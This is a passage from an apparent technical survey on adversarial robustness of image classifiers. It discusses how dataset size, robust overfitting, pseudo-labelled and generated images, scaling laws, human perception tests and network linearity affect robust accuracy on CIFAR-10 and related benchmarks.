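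Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five points of certified robust accuracy. Longer training on the same images helped much less, and its benefit shrank as training went on, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain from more images. The certified accuracy covered perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 36/255, or 0.14. An ℓ∞ attacker with the usual limit of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, about twelve times as far, so the gain of five points per doubling may not carry over to that setting.

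Prach and Lampert also found that a fully connected network, whose design does not encode how pixels are arranged, did about as well as a convolutional one after long training. Schmidt and colleagues had suggested that building more knowledge of images into a network might reduce its need for data. In these experiments, convolution did little for robustness, although it helps ordinary networks a great deal.

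### Robust overfitting

The length of training also affects robust accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust test accuracy throughout training. They cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing.

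Ordinary networks rarely behave like this. Practitioners usually train them for as long as they can, since accuracy on test images tends to keep improving even after a network has memorized its training set. Under adversarial training, Rice and colleagues found the decline on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Best robust accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at the end (%) | Decline (points) |
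|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

ImageNet shows the largest decline even though it has about 1.2 million training images, far more than the other datasets. But its images are spread across 1,000 categories, so each category has about 1,200, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

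The remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from the point in training when it performed best. This accounts for much of the apparent improvement from newer training methods. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES on CIFAR-10, which researchers generally regarded as a large improvement over plain PGD training. But that figure came from a network saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. When they applied early stopping to plain PGD training, it reached 57.7% with the same architecture and against the same attack, slightly better than TRADES.

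The 47% that Schmidt and colleagues reported probably has partly the same cause, since it is close to the final figure in the replication by Rice and colleagues. If so, the robust generalization gap of about 50 points that Schmidt and colleagues found overstates the shortage of data, because stopping training earlier would have raised test accuracy by several points with the same 50,000 images.

Using the test images to decide when to stop training would give an unfair advantage. Rice and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 training images and used those to choose the stopping point for a ResNet-18. The model reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% when the stopping point was chosen on the test set, so the advantage was negligible.

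They also tried standard remedies for overfitting on the ResNet-18: two penalties on large weights, cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images. After full training, the networks scored between 44.8% and 51.2%, all below the score with early stopping alone. Combining these remedies with early stopping did not significantly improve on early stopping alone.

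Only extra data clearly helped. With 500,000 additional photographs, the same kind of network reached 59.8% robust accuracy at its best point in training, 6.1 points above the best network trained without them. Robust accuracy no longer declined steadily towards the end of training, but it fluctuated so much that it averaged only 52.9% over the last five passes, so the gain depends on choosing a good moment to stop.

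These results support the data explanation more specifically than a subset curve does, because regularization penalties and data augmentation also reduce overfitting, yet they could not replace new photographs. But robust overfitting accounts for only about eight percentage points on CIFAR-10. Even at its best point in training, the wide ResNet misclassified 43% of attacked test images. Rice and colleagues saw robust accuracy decline at every network width, and wider networks still had higher peak robust accuracy, so having too many weights does not alone explain the decline.

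### Extra photographs with guessed labels

The 500,000 photographs came from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, in which Carmon and colleagues turned their theorem about unlabelled examples into a training method. As in the theorem, they first train a network in the ordinary way on the labelled images and use it to assign a label, called a pseudo-label, to each unlabelled image. They then train a new network on both sets with the TRADES loss. The first network does not have to be robust because it only labels unmodified images, and ordinary training gives the highest accuracy on those.

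The theorem guarantees a robust error of at most 0.1% in the Gaussian model if the learner has enough unlabelled examples. The number proven to be enough is 72 times the corresponding number of labelled examples. This factor does not grow with the number of inputs, but it comes from loose constants in the proofs and is of little use for estimating how many photographs a real network needs.

Carmon and colleagues looked for suitable images in 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10's photographs. Most images in that collection show none of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, so the researchers trained a classifier with an eleventh category for everything else and took the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each of the ten. They excluded any image close to one in the CIFAR-10 test set.

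Under the strongest attack tried at 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 55.4% for the published TRADES network to 62.5%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Because both improved, the gap between them narrowed by only 2.3 points, from 29.5 to 27.2.

The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training shrank more. Ordinary training gave about 96.0% clean accuracy without the new images and 96.4% with them, so adding the images reduced the loss from about 11.1 points to 6.7. The theorems of Chen and colleagues, in which more data can increase this loss, do not describe this result.

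A second experiment makes it unlikely that part of this gain came from the attack happening to work less well on the new network. Carmon and colleagues trained networks to give stable answers under random noise, then classified many noisy copies of each test image and took the most common answer. This procedure, randomized smoothing, gives a guarantee that does not depend on any particular attack. The extra photographs raised certified robust accuracy at a limit of 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%, and clean accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%.

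SVHN allows a cleaner test, because its 531,000 extra images come with correct labels. Carmon and colleagues trained once without those images, once with pseudo-labels and once with the true labels, all at a perturbation limit of 4/255:

| Training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean-robust gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7 | 75.3 | 19.4 |
| 73,000 labelled, 531,000 pseudo-labelled | 97.1 | 86.0 | 11.1 |
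| 604,000 labelled | 97.5 | 86.4 | 11.1 |

In this experiment, the clean-robust gap shrank by more than eight points. Nearly all of that gain came from the additional images, and true labels added less than half a point. This is some of the strongest evidence for the data explanation. But even with eight times as many images, a gap of 11 points remained, even though the perturbation limit was half the usual size.

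Uesato and colleagues independently studied the same question in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*. They kept the labels for a small random part of the CIFAR-10 and SVHN training sets and treated the rest as unlabelled. For comparison, they trained a "supervised oracle" with every true label to measure the best any labelling method could achieve. They also added images from 80 Million Tiny Images to CIFAR-10. Carmon and colleagues describe the resulting accuracy as comparable to their own.

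True labels matter more when the guessed labels are less accurate. *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* (2019) studies a labelling network that guessed only about 73% of CIFAR-10 labels and 82% of SVHN labels correctly. A better labelling method raised these figures to 80–90% on CIFAR-10 and around 90% on SVHN, and both clean and robust accuracy improved significantly. The network that labelled photographs for Carmon and colleagues had a clean accuracy of about 96%, which left far fewer errors for true labels to correct.

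Even so, the labelling network needs fairly few labels. When Carmon and colleagues kept only 8,000 of the CIFAR-10 labels, along with the 500,000 unlabelled photographs, robust accuracy was still higher than that of a network trained on 50,000 labelled images alone. The added images compensated for losing five sixths of the labels.

Carmon and colleagues also tried training on altered copies of the original images, made with cutout and with AutoAugment, a more elaborate set of transformations. Both methods significantly improved ordinary networks but did essentially nothing for robust ones, so new photographs evidently supply kinds of variation that these transformations do not. Robustness still improved noticeably when half of the new photographs were random images from the collection, so not all of them had to be relevant.

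Adding 100,000 photographs to a training set of 50,000 produced about half the gain of adding all 500,000. The gain per doubling of the training set hardly changed, although Carmon and colleagues call this diminishing returns. Growing from 50,000 to 150,000 images is about 1.6 doublings, and growing from 150,000 to 550,000 is about 1.9. Each stage added roughly three and a half points, or about two points per doubling. This estimate is rough because Carmon and colleagues had trouble tuning the training settings for different amounts of data.

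### Images from a generator

Real photographs of the right kind are hard to collect, so researchers also train on synthetic images. These usually come from a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal et al., 2021) took this approach, and *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021) reported that adversarial training benefits from generated images. Wang et al. used better diffusion models in 2023.

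On SVHN at 8/255, Wang and colleagues' network, trained with synthetic data, beat the best earlier network trained without it by 2.7 points in clean accuracy and 7.2 points in robust accuracy. The clean-robust gap fell from 36.0 to 31.6 points, and the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training fell from 5.2 to 2.6 points. As with the real photographs on CIFAR-10, about half of the lost clean accuracy came back, but most of the clean-robust gap remained. The comparison is not controlled, because the earlier network was also trained with a different method.

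It may seem odd that these images help. A generator trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs can produce images containing only information from those photographs and from the assumptions about images that its designers built in.

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every procedure that starts from n examples, including one that first trains a generator on them and then trains a classifier on the generator's output. If that procedure produces a more robust classifier from the same 50,000 photographs, then earlier procedures had not reached the highest robustness those photographs allow. The networks needed more images to train on, but some of the information they needed was already in the photographs. Gains from purely synthetic data are therefore weaker support for the data explanation than gains from new photographs.

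Generated images probably help by reducing robust overfitting. Ordinary adversarial training reuses the same photographs many times, and the network gradually learns to resist attacks on those particular images. A generator can supply so many different images that the network has little opportunity to memorize any of them. These images also differ from the originals in ways that cropping or blanking out patches cannot produce. The generator's design may also help, much as knowing that neighbouring pixels share a value reduced the number of examples needed in the Gaussian model.

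The generated images may not be essential. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports small gains from using a diffusion model's internal representations as an additional training signal. This fits the idea that a generator extracts something useful from the dataset that a classifier misses.

Prach and Lampert extended their subset curves with up to one million images from Wang and colleagues' generator. Certified robust accuracy continued to rise beyond 50,000 images. For 1-Lipschitz networks of a fixed size, the gains eventually faded, while their estimate for randomized smoothing kept rising. They suggest that the lower quality of generated images may partly explain why the gains faded.

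Some results with synthetic data also include information from outside the original dataset. The best 1-Lipschitz network that Prach and Lampert cite has 78.1% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and was trained on a million generated images. Its makers filtered those images with another model trained on 940 million images. The filtering may have added information that no one could extract from the 50,000 original training photographs.

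### Faint patterns that only ordinary networks can use

If robust learning needs more images, this may be because it cannot use the easiest clues. Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial task with clues that predict the label but are fainter than the perturbation limit. Prach and Lampert looked for similar clues in CIFAR-10. They had also proved that robust learning can require exponentially many examples on a task with one faint but perfect clue, even though ordinary learning is easy.

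One experiment used principal component analysis, which finds 3,072 perpendicular directions in the space of images and orders them by how much the training images vary along each. It removed some of these directions from every image and trained ordinary and 1-Lipschitz networks on what remained.

| Components kept | Share of variance (%) | Clean test accuracy, ordinary network (%) | Certified robust accuracy, training images (%) | Certified robust accuracy, test images (%) |
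|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |

The components from 513 onwards contain only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on them alone classified 85% of test images correctly. A robust network trained on the same components did no better than guessing, even on its training images, because the signal was too faint to survive the perturbations. An ordinary network reached 39% accuracy even with only the last 1,024 components, which contain 0.02% of the variance.

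The first 16 components, by contrast, contain most of the variance. Without the usual random crops and flips, a robust network could fit 97% of its training images from them, but it generalized poorly. When Prach and Lampert combined these 16 components with the faint ones and left out those in between, ordinary training still reached 86% accuracy, while robust test accuracy was only 35%. This altered dataset behaves much like the task in their proof, with strong features that are hard to learn from and faint ones that are easy.

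The finding also gives some support to Tanay and Griffin's boundary-tilting account, in which classifiers depend on directions along which real images hardly vary. CIFAR-10 contains many such directions, and they help with ordinary classification.

But the faint components explain only a small part of the gap on the full images. Without them, an ordinary network still had 91% clean accuracy, and a robust one had 61% certified accuracy. That 30-point gap is almost as large as the 32-point gap with all components present. Most of the difficulty must therefore come from how robust networks learn from the stronger components. These may contain their own mixture of easy faint clues and harder strong ones, but this experiment does not separate them.

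### The same images with different pixel values

The number of images is not the only property of a dataset that affects robustness. Ding and colleagues kept all the CIFAR-10 images and changed only their contrast. They pushed each pixel x, on a scale from 0 to 1, towards black or white with the formula

$$\hat x = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{sgn}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}$$

Setting p = 2 leaves an image unchanged, and larger values make it more saturated. Separate networks were trained and tested on each version, always with an attack at 8/255. At p = 16, the photographs look garish but are still recognizable, and networks with ordinary training were almost as accurate as on the originals. With adversarial training, robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. The gap between clean and robust accuracy shrank from 42 points to less than one, with no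 additional images.

The reason may be how far the pixels are from mid-grey. In the original images, a change of 8/255 can push a pixel just below mid-grey to the other side. At p = 16, even the pixels closest to mid-grey are about 64/255 away from it, eight times as far as the attacker can move them, so the network can always determine which side a pixel came from. This resembles the Bernoulli model, in which rounding made robust learning as easy as ordinary learning.

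Saturation does not defend the original CIFAR-10 images, because the attacker in these experiments perturbs the images after they are saturated. An attacker who perturbed them before saturation could move a pixel from 127/255 to 135/255, and the formula would turn that into a jump from 0.25 to 0.85.

Ding and colleagues tested two other explanations, found neither sufficient, and left the cause open. Saturated pixels lie close to the ends of the permitted range, which leaves the attacker less room to change them, but allowing perturbations to go beyond the range made little difference. Saturation also moves the classes further apart, but robust accuracy still differed across versions of MNIST rescaled to have equal distances between classes.

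For the data explanation, this means that whether 50,000 images are enough depends on how large the perturbations are compared with the details that distinguish the classes. This agrees with the proofs, in which the number of examples needed depends on the distribution as well as the dimension. It is therefore risky to compare the effect of dataset size across SVHN, MNIST and CIFAR-10, since their pixel values differ in much the same way.

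### Quantity, variety, training time and network size

Most of these experiments change several things at once. The networks with the best scores were usually trained on more images, but they are also larger and were trained for longer. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' network, trained with synthetic images, scored about 11 points higher under AutoAttack than Carmon and colleagues' network, trained with extra photographs. But Wang and colleagues also used a hundred times as many extra images and a network with 70 layers instead of 28, so the synthetic images were not necessarily better than real ones.

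Training time is the easiest of these to control. Prach and Lampert held computation fixed when they trained on subsets of the data, and still found a strong effect of dataset size, at least for 1-Lipschitz networks. They did not hold it fixed in their experiments with generated images. Every network made the same number of passes through its data, so networks trained on larger datasets got more updates.

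The effect of network size is harder to isolate because it depends on the amount of data. On CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues found that widening a network beyond a modest size raised robust accuracy on the training images but not on test images. Rice and colleagues compared networks of different widths at their best point in training and found that performance kept improving with width. Early stopping may explain the disagreement, since overfitting can erase a wider network's advantage when it trains to the end.

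Prach and Lampert argue that network size does not limit robust accuracy when the training set has 50,000 images. Their 1-Lipschitz networks could fit the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly under attack, and one did so with a Euclidean attack limit of 1, seven times the usual limit for such networks. They expect larger networks to become necessary once the dataset grows by a few orders of magnitude. The diminishing gains from a million generated images suggest that a fixed network may become too small before the dataset grows that much.

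They also built a single architecture that can learn either high clean accuracy or certified robustness, but not both together. With one setting of its loss function, it reached 93.2% clean accuracy and no certified robustness, and with another it reached 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified robust accuracy. The restrictions on 1-Lipschitz networks therefore do not prevent them from generalizing on unmodified images. This makes a poor choice of architecture a less likely explanation for their low robust accuracy, though a very different architecture might still need fewer images.

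The effect of more training data is easily confused with the effect of a larger network. In the largest comparison of dataset sizes, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 existing vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Models with ten times as much training data were fooled about 3.2 percentage points less often, but they were usually also larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues estimated both effects together, ten times as much data was associated with a drop of less than half a point, and ten times as many weights with a drop of about 12.5 points.

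These numbers are weak evidence about the gap in adversarially trained classifiers. None of the 36 models had gone through adversarial training, although Zimmerli and colleagues separately fine-tuned three networks on images overlaid with geometric patterns. The attacks included such patterns, random colour changes and artistic renditions of objects, with no limit on the size of the change. They did not search for the worst small perturbation, unlike the attacks used to measure robust accuracy at 8/255.

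The selection of images may also matter more than their number. In the same comparison, the model that was hardest to fool had learned from 142 million carefully chosen images. Models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web came close but did not match it. These models also differed in their training methods, so the choice of images may not fully explain the result. SVHN comes closest to testing quantity alone, but its extra images are easier than the original ones, so adding them changes the mixture of images as well as the number.

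## Scaling laws and tests on human viewers

If researchers add training images but keep the same network, the gains eventually fade, and it is hard to tell whether the data have stopped helping or the network is too small. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore varied network size, number of images and image quality together, on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. They fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results and used it to estimate how robust much larger networks could become.

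They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from three types of generator. Running one generator with fewer denoising steps produced deliberately poor images, which brought the total to seven quality levels. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs. A lower FID is better, and the seven levels ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

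Bartoldson and colleagues trained with ten-step PGD and the TRADES loss, using nearly every image only once. To save computation, they measured robust accuracy with 40-step PGD, which gives results about one point higher than AutoAttack does.

### The fitted law

The main version of the law has one term for network size, one for data and one that neither can reduce:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B'}{D^{0.23}} + E'$$

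$$B' = 9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}, \qquad E' = 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and L is the TRADES loss on the test set. Doubling N or D shrinks the corresponding term by about 15%.

Image quality affects the last two terms. Poor images raise E', the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become. They also lower B', so adding more of them helps less.

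A straight line converts the loss into robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

For images with an FID of 14.26, for example, E' is 0.74. Even an infinitely large network trained on infinitely many of these images would reach only about 70% robust accuracy.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the basic constants to runs with their best images and the quality exponents to runs at three other quality levels. The formula accurately predicted the loss at two held-out levels but fitted the poorest images badly. They excluded runs in which networks with fewer than 100 million weights trained on more than 10 million good images, because small networks underfitted such large datasets. Including those runs changes the constant only from 0.48 to 0.49.

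### A worked prediction

Their most robust network is a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million weights. It trained on 500 million images, with one real photograph for every seven synthetic ones. Both numbers lie outside the range used for the fit, which makes this network a fair test of the law. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms are

$$L \approx 0.059 + 0.075 + 0.561 = 0.695$$

and the predicted robust accuracy is 73.6%. The measured value was 73.71% under AutoAttack, or roughly one point more under the PGD attack that the law describes. The prediction is therefore about a point too low, possibly because of the real photographs.

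The same calculation divides up the network's predicted errors:

| Source of the loss | Robust accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|
| Limited network size | 4.4 |
| Limited number of images | 5.6 |
| Imperfect image quality | 6.1 |
| Remaining constant, 0.48 | 10.2 |

By this estimate, having too few images and imperfect images together reduces accuracy nearly three times as much as limited network size does, which supports the data explanation. The row for image quality applies only when the network and dataset are unlimited. Using the same number of images, but perfect ones, would add about 4.3 points.

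The formula implied that Wang and colleagues had trained too large a network on too few images, and a direct comparison supports this. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network (79 million weights instead of 267 million) on more images. Its robust accuracy was 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

### The predicted ceiling

With an unlimited network, unlimited images and an FID of zero, the predicted loss falls to 0.48 and predicted robust accuracy reaches a ceiling of 89.8%. With images from the best generator in the study, the ceiling drops to about 84%.

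Robust accuracy rises very slowly with computation. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, which comes to 1.4 × 10²¹ for the network with 73.71% robust accuracy. Ten times as much computation would add only about 2.4 points. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level robustness would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

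With the published constants, the best use of 10³⁰ operations would be to train a network with about 3 trillion weights on 45 trillion images. Its predicted robust accuracy is 88.7%, slightly below the 90.46% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for people. The human estimate is just above the formula's ceiling, so, taken literally, the formula implies that no amount of compute would reach it. The 10³⁰ figure is best read as the point where the curve has almost flattened out.

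The ceiling depends partly on the choice of formula. A more complex version, which fits all seven quality levels, has a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which gives a ceiling of about 87%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simple power law with no constant. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below the main formula's lower limit of 0.56 for those images. The experiments cannot show which formula is right, because the largest run used for the fits took only about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations.

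The conversion from loss to accuracy is another weak point. The line fits the observed networks well, but the ceiling lies at a much lower loss than any of them achieved. The relationship cannot stay linear indefinitely, because the line exceeds 100% accuracy at losses below 0.34. An FID of zero is also an imperfect substitute for unlimited real data, because a generator that copied existing photographs could score close to zero without adding any information.

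Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, fitted a scaling law to 320 CIFAR-10 networks. Under this law, robust accuracy grows as computation to the power 0.01, with no ceiling. Ten times as much computation would raise their best robust accuracy, 60.14%, by only 1.4 points. The two studies, which share an author, both found that scaling helps very little, but they differ on whether robust accuracy eventually stops rising.

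Small details of training can matter more than scale. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a published network with 63.58% robust accuracy and reached only 59.92%, despite checking their code and settings carefully. According to their scaling law, a hundredfold increase in computation would not make up the difference.

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) estimates a much lower ceiling, based on how often images are inherently ambiguous. For CIFAR-10, it puts the highest possible certified accuracy between 67% and 75%, even at a limit of only 2/255. This is hard to reconcile with *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which reports a network with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. That network must be at least as accurate against the weaker attacker at 2/255, so either AutoAttack misses many successful perturbations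 or the estimated ceiling is too low.

### The test on human viewers

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether their ceiling reflected a flaw in the scaling law or a real limit. An attack might change an image so much that its original label no longer fits, and a classifier that sees as people do would then be marked wrong. They therefore looked at the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack had fooled their network (73.71% robust accuracy).

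Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of every image and then the clean version, choosing among the ten categories and marking their confidence as low or high. They worked in batches of 100 over several days. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked versions.

On average, the three people chose the original label for about 64% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 did so for 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly under attack, which gives an average human accuracy of 90.46% on the whole test set, close to the predicted ceiling. The claim that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their original labels is based on the remaining 9.5%.

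People also judged the images one at a time. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one judge gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most judges chose the same wrong category as the network. For instance, one horse had come to look like a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

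Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human average from 90.46% to 96.46%. The human average rises partly because the rule removes images that people got wrong.

### How far the human estimate can be trusted

Three judges from the study's own team are too few to give a precise figure. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge this and have put 25 of the images online as the *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*, which asks visitors to label each attacked image before its clean version.

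Some of the human errors were not due to the attack. The judges' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions. If this means percentage points, they mislabelled about 11% of the clean versions. Only about 6.6 of the 9.5 points of human error would then come from the attack, and the rest would come from photographs that were already hard to recognize. The judges labelled the clean versions just after seeing the attacked ones, which could have raised or lowered their accuracy on the clean versions.

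Other features of the test make people look more robust than they are. People would probably mislabel a few of the 7,371 images they never saw. More importantly, AutoAttack optimized the perturbations to fool the network, and an attacker who could optimize against human vision might fool people more often. The 90.46% figure is therefore closer to an upper bound on human robust accuracy than to a measurement of it.

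The network used to perturb an image also affects whether people find the image confusing. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested this with online participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories. The perturbations came from versions of one network that differed only in how strongly they had been adversarially trained.

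Perturbations made with the ordinarily trained version hardly affected people. With an adversarially trained version and the largest perturbations, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack targeted a particular wrong category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Showing the images for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

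These results make it more plausible that attacks on very robust networks change what people see, but they do not confirm the estimate of one image in ten. Gaziv and colleagues used larger ImageNet pictures and a Euclidean limit of 30, while an attacker restricted to 8/255 can move a picture of that size by at most about 12. People also needed perturbations about twice as strong as the network did to make errors at the same rate.

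*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) provides a little evidence at 8/255 itself. It describes a lecture audience that saw two attacked images and chose a category for each from a short list. Most of the audience chose the same wrong categories as the attacked model, road for a house and mountain for a sea. The model was of a very different kind, and two images chosen for a lecture cannot show how common such cases are.

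A network that makes the same mistake as people on some images does not necessarily classify images the way people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested robust ImageNet classifiers and found that their category boundaries differed substantially from human ones.

An invalid image is still informative about other networks, because a permitted change that makes people see a horse as a dog can be used against any classifier. A classifier could still label the changed image "horse", and the measured distances between CIFAR-10 classes allow for one that always keeps the original label, but it would then disagree with people about what the changed image shows. A different attack might also make some of the other 7,371 images invalid.

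Rewarding a network for keeping the original label when an image is altered can make it less like human vision. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) altered images so that people would see a different class. For 55 of 100 images made by one such attack, at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new label. Networks that were more robust to ordinary adversarial examples tended to agree with people less often on the altered images.

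Training may have the same problem. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that could pass for either a horse or a dog after the ten-step attack used in training, but the network is still trained to label it a horse. If such images are common, adversarial training teaches some wrong labels, which could contribute to the loss of accuracy. They call this result preliminary and do not count how many images are affected.

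### Dividing up the missing accuracy

The 73.71% network is 26.3 points short of perfect robust accuracy. How much of that is unavoidable depends on which estimate one accepts:

| Basis of the estimate | Unavoidable (points) | Left over (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Main scaling law | 10.2 | 16.1 |
| More complex scaling law | 13.2 | 13.1 |
| Average human error | 9.5 | 16.8 |
| Human error due to the attack | 6.6 | 19.7 |
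| Images judged invalid | 7.3 | 19.0 |

These estimates suggest that a quarter to a half of the missing accuracy may be unavoidable at 8/255. The range is not a confidence interval, and it would be wider if it included the power law without a ceiling. For the 75.28% network, the amount left over is about 1.6 points smaller in every row.

The scaling law does not predict clean accuracy, so the clean-robust gap has to be calculated separately. The network with 73.71% robust accuracy has 93.68% clean accuracy, a gap of 20.0 points. If the attack caused 6.6 points of human error, about a third of the gap may exist because the attack changed what the images appear to show. The other two thirds would need another explanation, such as too little data or too much linearity.

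### One family of networks

All the networks in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues were WideResNets with the same activation function, SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The scaling law therefore cannot be used to test the linearity explanation. If SiLU WideResNets respond too linearly to their inputs, and neither more weights nor more images change this, the resulting errors would be part of the constant 0.48. A different kind of network might have a lower constant or improve faster with size.

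The main reason to attribute the constant to the images instead of the networks is that the ceiling of 89.8% is close to the human estimate of 90.46%. But the ceiling applies to an infinitely large network facing attacks designed for it, while the human estimate comes from images designed to fool a much smaller network. Both numbers are also uncertain by several points, so their agreement could be a coincidence.

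Debenedetti and colleagues trained some WideResNets with the ReLU activation function and others with GELU, another smooth alternative to ReLU. They found that synthetic data, the training loss and the number of weights were the most useful features for predicting robust accuracy, and that the activation function was less important. Because ReLU and GELU are so similar, this result is weak evidence about what a much less linear network could achieve.

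No later study appears to have refitted the law, but one result shows that its constants are not the same for all networks. Amini and colleagues took the 73.71% network and, before each activation function, added a step that replaces values close to their average with the average itself. This raised robust accuracy to 75.28% without retraining and hardly changed clean accuracy. Under the law, the same gain without this step would have taken about four times as much training computation.

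## Measuring and increasing the linearity of trained networks

The errors that scaling cannot remove could come from the images, or from using networks that all respond too linearly. Researchers have examined the second possibility by measuring how linear trained networks are and by training networks to be more linear. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks are more linear near their images than ordinarily trained ones, and rewarding linearity makes them slightly more robust. How to interpret these results depends heavily on what is linear, though. One of the main measures gives a truly linear classifier a high nonlinearity score if an attack can fool it.

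### Counting linear segments

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so a straight line between two images divides into segments on which the output is a linear function of the input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) showed how to find every segment exactly.

Their introductory example is a tiny network for loan applications. Its inputs are a person's age and income in thousands of dollars, and its outputs are an approval score and a premium:

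$$\text{score} = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1.7\,\text{age} + \text{income} + 3), \qquad \text{premium} = \mathrm{ReLU}(2\,\text{age} - 1.3\,\text{income} + 3)$$

Suppose someone earns $30,000 at age 20 and expects a steady rise to $50,000 at age 30. The value inside the first ReLU rises from −1 to 2 and crosses zero at age 23⅓. The value inside the second falls from 4 to −2 and crosses zero at age 26⅔. The line therefore has three segments. In the first, the score is zero and the premium falls. In the second, both change. In the third, the premium is zero and the score rises.

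The same reasoning works for large networks. Along a straight line, the value entering a first-layer unit changes at a constant rate, so it changes sign at most once. If it changes sign between q at one end and r at the other, it reaches zero at a fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along. The zero points of all the first-layer units divide the line into segments. Within each segment, the values entering the second layer also change at constant rates, so the same calculation divides the segment further, and so on through the network. For three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, the line from an all-black image to a test photograph had about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 segments on average.

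To study adversarial examples, Sotoudeh and Thakur drew one line from a test image to its FGSM version and another to a version with a random perturbation of the same size. They counted the segments of each line on which the network is linear and divided by the line's length to get a density. A 3% FGSM perturbation caused an ordinary network to misclassify one photograph of a bird as a cat. For that photograph, the density was 213 along the FGSM line and 129 along the random line.

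They repeated this for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained with ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, or DiffAI, a method for training provably robust networks. The table gives median ratios of densities.

| Densities compared | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack direction / random direction, ordinary training | 1.36 | 1.78 |
| Attack direction / random direction, PGD training | 1.22 | 1.84 |
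| Attack direction / random direction, DiffAI | 0.98 | 1.67 |
| Ordinary training / PGD training, attack direction | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| Ordinary training / DiffAI, attack direction | 3.05 | 3.37 |

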